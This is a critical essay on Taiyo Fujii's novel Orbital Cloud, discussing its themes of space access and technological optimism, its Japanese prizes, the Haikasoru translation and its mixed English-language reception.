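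But Jahanshah is a strong counterexample to the claim about poor imitations, because with almost no resources he devised something the space agencies had not put into practice. His career supports Sekiguchi on one point, since the idea needed a government's money to reach orbit. Yet it also shows that talent in excluded countries is going to waste, and Sekiguchi does not answer that part of Shiraishi's complaint.

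Kazumi, who calls the tether "a dream come true", responds to an engineer whose directors ignored him by offering him a chance to show the world what he can do, instead of arguing. The offer directly addresses that neglect. It also suggests a better way to help poorer countries, because engineers anywhere could build the tether if its inventors published the design openly. Kazumi doesn't develop the idea or say who would pay for the launches.

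Fujii therefore answers the personal grievance better than the political one. He shows convincingly why the attack is wrong, but no character offers Iran or the African countries another way into space. The complete review's complaint that he treats many of his interesting ideas too simplistically is fair here. He does take the villain seriously, though. *A review by quaelegit* calls it odd that the only character with any development is one of the villains.

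### Fujii's "positive" science fiction

Fujii intended the novel to be hopeful. He told Mamatas that he lived in the best world ever, with less violence and poverty than before, and that he had no doubt people would improve it further. In an earlier interview, Gizmodo's *Technology Will Save Our Future, According To Japanese SF Author Taiyo Fujii*, he gave a personal reason. A teacher once showed his class at school a picture of a baby in a test tube, which terrified them. Thirty years later, he and his wife had a son through in vitro fertilisation. A scan showed the baby was breech, so they chose a Caesarean section, and a surgeon then stopped his wife's bleeding with a stent. Fujii said that he would have been childless in the early 1970s, and a widower as well in the 1980s. He conceded that technology can also kill people, eliminate jobs or make people sad.

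Fujii rejects the science fiction plot he calls the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which a scientist or engineer carelessly harnesses too much power. The name comes from the tale of a pupil who enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. Fujii objected that these stories usually blame someone who is too young, too poor or too careless, and said that "in reality, this doesn't happen". He told Mamatas that problems do occur, but engineers and scientists stop many of them before they become critical because they want the future to be better than the past.

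*Orbital Cloud* avoids that plot in the strict sense. Jahanshah is young and poor, but he loses control of his invention because others take it, not because he is careless. The Cloud stays under Shiraishi's control throughout. The defenders, most of them technical people, then stop the worst of the attack.

Even so, the story illustrates Fujii's claim awkwardly. His engineers prevent a catastrophe that another engineer, Shiraishi, has planned with the same kind of skills. Care and competence don't protect against an expert who means to do harm, and Shiraishi has both. He also doesn't fit the idea that engineers struggle on because they want a better future, since he wants one too and is willing to let people die for it.

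Fujii told Gizmodo that he got the idea of writing a novel after the earthquake and Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. The accident tests the claim further, because experts had found the danger in time and the plant's operator failed to use what they knew. Three years earlier, a study for the company had estimated that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres there, far above the plant's defences, but managers put off acting on it.

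That is close to Shiraishi's complaint about JAXA, and it suggests a narrower claim, which the novel supports much better, that engineers prevent disasters when the people in charge listen to them. The officials in Seattle listen to Kazumi and Akari, and the defence works. North Korea listened to Shiraishi when JAXA's directors did not.

The SF Encyclopedia describes Fujii's work differently, as a "cynical application of the tropes of Cyberpunk", the branch of science fiction about computer networks, corporate power and people on the margins. It describes his characters as technicians and janitors who clean up what computers leave behind, such as "zombie" apps and old code that lingers like hazardous waste. That description of their jobs fits *Orbital Cloud*, whose hero runs a website about falling space debris.

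The word "cynical" fits the novel less well. Lingen joked that only scientific notation could express how much more cheerful it was than *The Three-Body Problem*, Liu Cixin's bleak Chinese bestseller, and Publishers Weekly complained of "awkwardly cheesy inspirational speeches" at the end. Discussing another of his stories with Lupo in *Author Spotlight*, Fujii said he wanted to show how people "stand resolutely in a technology-flooded world".

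The two views are easier to reconcile if the cynicism applies to systems and the optimism to the people who maintain them. Fujii clearly distrusts online advertising, for example. In *Orbital Cloud*, an advertisement carries the code that falsifies a leader's speech. According to the SF Encyclopedia, hackers in his 2018 novel *Hello World* develop an ad blocker that can filter out government propaganda.

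### The CIA and the billionaires

Some readers thought Fujii too trusting of American power. Kyra Boisseree was uncomfortable with the portrayal of the CIA and the US military, and summed up the book's message as "the CIA monitors everything, but that's actually a good thing for us". The objection is strong because government control of communications and aerial surveillance are plainly oppressive in the Tehran scenes, while in the American scenes a powerful intelligence agency is mostly a helpful partner with good resources. North Korean agents are hunting Kazumi and Akari, so the pair have reason to be grateful for the agency's protection, but that doesn't explain who would restrain it afterwards.

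Fujii returned to the question in his 2015 police novel *Big Data Connect*. According to the SF Encyclopedia, the novel is partly about how far modern law enforcement can use the same methods as the cyber-criminals it pursues.

Alexander, writing on Goodreads in 2023, called the politics "wacky" and thought it untimely to present North Korea as the dire global threat and China as a sleeping dragon. China was already a major space power in the period Fujii describes. A 2011 American law barred NASA from most cooperation with China, which went on to build up its own programme and brought rocks back from the Moon in December 2020, the month when the novel takes place. China's example would have given Sekiguchi a better argument, since China had been excluded and had caught up without destroying anyone's satellites, though few countries could afford to do the same.

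Boisseree disliked the business-friendly ending, all the more because she hated the Smarks. Alexander noted that the book treats space itself as a liberating and benevolent force. The ending also raises the question of access again. Private companies could make it cheaper to reach orbit, which would help poorer countries more than Shiraishi's attack could. But the companies would also decide whom to carry and at what price, and an inventor as poor as Jahanshah could not have paid for a place in Smark's hotel.

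## The Japanese awards and the English reception

*Orbital Cloud* had won both its Japanese prizes before the English edition came out in 2017. Some Goodreads readers of that edition disliked the CIA's role and the business-friendly ending.

### The prizes and their dates

The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan, which Fujii chaired from 2015, has given the Nihon SF Taisho since 1980. The award is open to novels and almost any other kind of work. Past winners include Katsuhiro Otomo's manga *Domu*, the monster film *Gamera 2*, the animated series *Neon Genesis Evangelion* and a history of controversies in Japanese science fiction.

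A small committee chooses the winner. For the 45th prize, it had five members, and the winner received a certificate, a trophy and one million yen, about 6,600 dollars (Anime News Network, 2025). The field is small enough for conflicts of interest to arise. One committee member, Haruna Ikezawa, had a nominated work that year and took part in the selection only in writing, according to File 770's *45th Japan SF Grand Prize*.

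Members of the annual Japanese science fiction convention vote on the Seiun, and they may add any eligible work to the list of recommendations that fan groups draw up (The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, *Seiun Award*). Although "seiun" is Japanese for "nebula", Loo (2015), in *Yamato 2199, Moyashimon, Aoi Honō Win Seiun Awards*, compares the Seiun to the Hugo, which members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on, and the Taisho to the Nebula, the American writers' prize.

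*Orbital Cloud* shared the 35th Taisho with *My Humanity*, a book of stories by Satoshi Hase. The committee named two winners in seven of the ten years from 2011 to 2020. VIZ's press release for the translation of *Orbital Cloud* doesn't mention Hase. On 29 August 2015, the novel also won the Seiun for best Japanese novel at that year's convention in Yonago. Only four earlier novels had won both prizes.

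The book also came first in "Best SF of 2014", a ranking in the Japanese monthly *SF Magazine*. The press release calls this and the two prizes "a rare triple-crown victory". The ranking is the least independent of the three honours, because Hayakawa publishes both the magazine and the novel. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction remarks that Hayakawa's books and magazine stories have also won so many Seiuns that a cynic might rename them the Hayakawa Awards. That could simply reflect how much of Japan's science fiction Hayakawa publishes.

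VIZ and The Japan Times date the Taisho win to 2014, while the author biography on Goodreads gives 2015. The prize's calendar explains the difference. The 45th prize covered works released between September 2023 and August 2024, and the association announced the winner in February 2025. On the same calendar, a novel from February 2014 would compete for the 2014 prize and win it in February 2015, which is when Loo says Fujii won.

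The biography in AbeBooks' *Taiyo Fujii* wrongly credits him with the 36th Taisho, which went to Kōshū Tani and Hiroyuki Morioka. Loo confuses Fujii's first two books, writing that he self-published *Orbital Cloud* and that *Gene Mapper* won a Taisho in 2014. Fujii self-published *Gene Mapper*, which was only nominated for the prize.

### Haikasoru and the translation

On 20 June 2015 The Japan Times reported that there were no plans yet to translate *Orbital Cloud*. The novel won the Seiun ten weeks later, in the same month that Fujii spoke on several panels at the World Science Fiction Convention in Spokane, Washington. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that a Seiun usually draws the attention of English-language publishers such as Haikasoru. The order of events is consistent with the prize having led to the translation, but Haikasoru was already publishing *Gene Mapper* in English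 and might have taken Fujii's second novel without the prize.

Viz Media announced the Haikasoru imprint in January 2009 and described it as the first English-language imprint dedicated to Japanese science fiction. It planned to publish twelve novels a year (Loo, 2009, *Viz Starts Haikasoru Novel Imprint for Sci-Fi, Fantasy*). The first four included *All You Need Is Kill*, which Hollywood later filmed as *Edge of Tomorrow*. The imprint's editor, Nick Mamatas, explained in an interview that "Haikasoru" is the Japanese pronunciation of "High Castle", after Philip K. Dick's *The Man in the High Castle*, a novel in which Japan has won the Second World War (summarised in Loo, 2009, *Haikasoru Plans 1 More Book from Brave Story's Miyabe*).

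Haikasoru stopped acquiring books less than three years after it published *Orbital Cloud*. Locus' *Haikasoru on Hiatus* (2019) reported that its editor-in-chief, Masumi Washington, had announced a break from new acquisitions after the tenth volume of *Legend of the Galactic Heroes*, due on 19 November 2019. The Japan Times (2020) named Fujii among the imprint's authors and expressed hope that the hiatus would be brief. Fujii later shared a second Seiun for *Man Kind*, a novel that *SF Magazine* serialised until 2021, but by then Haikasoru, which had published both his earlier novels in English, was no longer buying books.

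### The reviews

The translation drew a modest number of reviews, most of them in the months around publication.

| Reviewer | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| M. A. Orthofer, the complete review | 12 March 2017 | Grade B, "reasonably entertaining" |
| Strange Horizons, in its translation magazine *Samovar* | 27 March 2017 | Strongly favourable |
| Publishers Weekly | 8 May 2017 | Disappointing despite a clever idea |
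| Lunan, in *Interzone* | July–August 2017 | "Thoroughly gripping" |
| Lingen | Undated | Favourable, for readers who like hard science fiction |
| Barnes & Noble | Undated | Enthusiastic |

Barnes & Noble also sells the book, which is a reason to discount its praise a little. The American writer Ken Liu called the novel "one of the best hard SF novels of the year," but his quote is publicity. It appears in Mamatas's interview with Fujii, which Viz posted on the day of release.

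Nearly everyone liked the technical material. Even Publishers Weekly found the tether "a compelling idea". Orthofer thought Fujii presented the science well, from the telescope work to the running of the space hotel, and appreciated his attention to detail, such as dating the Tehran scenes by the Persian calendar. Jessica, a Goodreads reader who enjoyed little else in the book, said the science was the most satisfying part.

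This is praise for how interesting the science is and how Fujii explains it, with little about whether he got it right. Strange Horizons calls the orbital mechanics accurate, but its review does not check any of the figures, including the impossible 17.7 kilometres per second. Charl, the Goodreads reader, was the one who looked for errors.

Reviewers disagree about the amount of science in the novel. The Barnes & Noble reviewer thought Fujii gives just enough to make the plot work. Orthofer thought there was a lot, some of it on fairly peripheral matters, and Lingen warned that anyone who hates calculations about orbits would "straight-up hate this book". Readers' expertise doesn't seem to determine how they react to the science. The Strange Horizons reviewer claims to shiver at the word "calculus" but enjoyed the novel because the plot to destroy the satellites is easy to follow even when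 the calculations are not. Lunan, who writes a column about space, was sure of what was happening in orbit but sometimes got lost in the computing. A Goodreads reader called Lady Tea gave up after about 125 pages because she found too many terms and calculations she didn't understand.

### Characters and plot

The characters divided the critics more. The Barnes & Noble review called them "recognizably flawed and human" and praised the novel for not making any of them a superhuman spy. That is hard to reconcile with its enthusiasm for Kazumi and Akari, who find solutions before anyone else can.

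Most other reviewers thought the characters thin but disagreed about how much it mattered. Lingen wrote that they exist mainly to serve the speculation, "and that's okay". Strange Horizons sometimes wished for fuller characters, but decided that human ingenuity and the technology it produces were the real protagonists. Lindsay, on Goodreads in September 2017, suggested that the fast plot and so much commentary on aerospace and computing leave little room for character. The number of locations probably made characterization harder too. Orthofer thought the constant movement between them kept the action going but made the novel very busy.

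Publishers Weekly makes a more damaging complaint, that "inexplicable character actions" drive the plot twists. Thin characters can still behave sensibly, but a thriller suffers badly if readers can't see why people act as they do. However, Publishers Weekly gives no examples in its one-paragraph review, and mistakenly says that Kazumi first spots the cloud rather than the rocket stage.

In the Complete Review, Orthofer found the secret agents on every side a little too good to be true and concluded that the thriller was "definitely not Fujii's strength". Yet he thought the novel kept up at least some tension for almost all of its more than 500 pages. A Goodreads reader in August 2025 thought it was about 150 pages too long.

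Lunan found the novel gripping, though he criticized the family coincidence and the missile that happens to disable the tethers. He thought such a convenient rescue might be unavoidable because the suspense depends on a weapon that seems unstoppable, but this is generous to Fujii, who chose to make the weapon seem that way.

Some of the disagreement comes from what readers expected. Lunan thought comparisons with *The Martian*, Andy Weir's novel about an astronaut stranded on Mars, were inevitable, and the Japanese convention had given that book the Seiun for best translated novel on the same day as Fujii's prize. But he considered Michael Crichton a fairer comparison, because Fujii's characters fight one another through machines, whereas Weir's hero struggles against nature. Nicoll, on 4 April 2017, introduced the book as a "standalone science fiction thriller". Marie Labrousse, on Goodreads,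 wanted more of the science fiction, especially Fujii's long-term view of space exploration, and regretted that the plot was a race against time lasting less than a week.

### Prose and translation

Orthofer called much of the writing "too basic and hackneyed", and Stephen Rowland on Goodreads hated its clichés. Lunan thought the translator deserved special credit for keeping such a technical story clear, which is compatible with these criticisms because clear prose can still be dull.

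Lingen noticed places where Timothy Silver seemed to be looking for a way to render "so desu ne", a common Japanese phrase of agreement that sounds odd when characters keep repeating it in English. She also thought that hard science fiction was easier to translate decently than more lyrical writing, because the technical terms have more obvious equivalents. Two Goodreads reviewers said they couldn't tell whether the author or the translator was responsible for what they disliked.

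No one can tell from the English alone whether the phrasing is Fujii's or Silver's, and none of these reviewers compares it with the Japanese. An editor may also have altered the prose. In a January 2010 interview that Viz Media quoted, Mamatas said he had found excellent translators for Haikasoru but could also "nudge and pull and yank and tug at the work". If he did the same with *Orbital Cloud*, some of the phrasing is neither Fujii's nor Silver's.

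### Why the response differed abroad

On 12 February 2026 Goodreads showed 325 ratings, with an average of 3.57 out of five. Fifty-six per cent of them were four or five stars, and 13 per cent were one or two. These readers had chosen a long, technical novel in translation, so the general public might have rated it lower. The small number of ratings suggests that the book was overlooked more than disliked. One Goodreads reviewer wrote in December 2017 that it had swept awards in Japan but had not received much attention in English.

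The contrast with Japan is probably smaller than it looks. Four of the six critics in the table liked the book, and only Publishers Weekly was plainly disappointed. A prize also shows only that a book beat its rivals in one year, not how many voters disliked it, whereas reviews and star ratings include negative opinions.

A novel that wins both Japanese prizes can succeed in English too. Project Itoh's *Harmony*, the previous novel to win both, was also published in English by Haikasoru and received a special citation from the Philip K. Dick Award, an American prize for paperback science fiction.

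Any further explanation is conjecture. Voters at a science fiction convention are probably more patient with orbital calculations than the booksellers and librarians who read Publishers Weekly. The enthusiasm of Lingen and Lunan, who both know hard science fiction well, fits this idea, but the Strange Horizons reviewer who dreads calculus does not.

American readers may also have noticed mistakes about their own country that Japanese readers missed. Publishers Weekly complained of inaccuracies in the setting without specifying them, and Lingen recognised Japanese assumptions in the American characters.

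The delay may have hurt the book too. The story is set in December 2020, almost seven years after the Japanese edition came out in 2014 but less than four years after the translation. In 2017, Lunan thought the story was still just possible, provided North Korea began launching the parts soon.

Now that 2020 has passed, the novel is no longer a forecast, but its subject has become more pressing. Lunan republished his review in The Orkney News on 6 July 2025 because he was preparing a column on how the huge new satellite constellations would affect the debris problem. A reader commented that the plot was "a touch too realistic for comfort", but that American billionaires might be a greater threat than North Korea.
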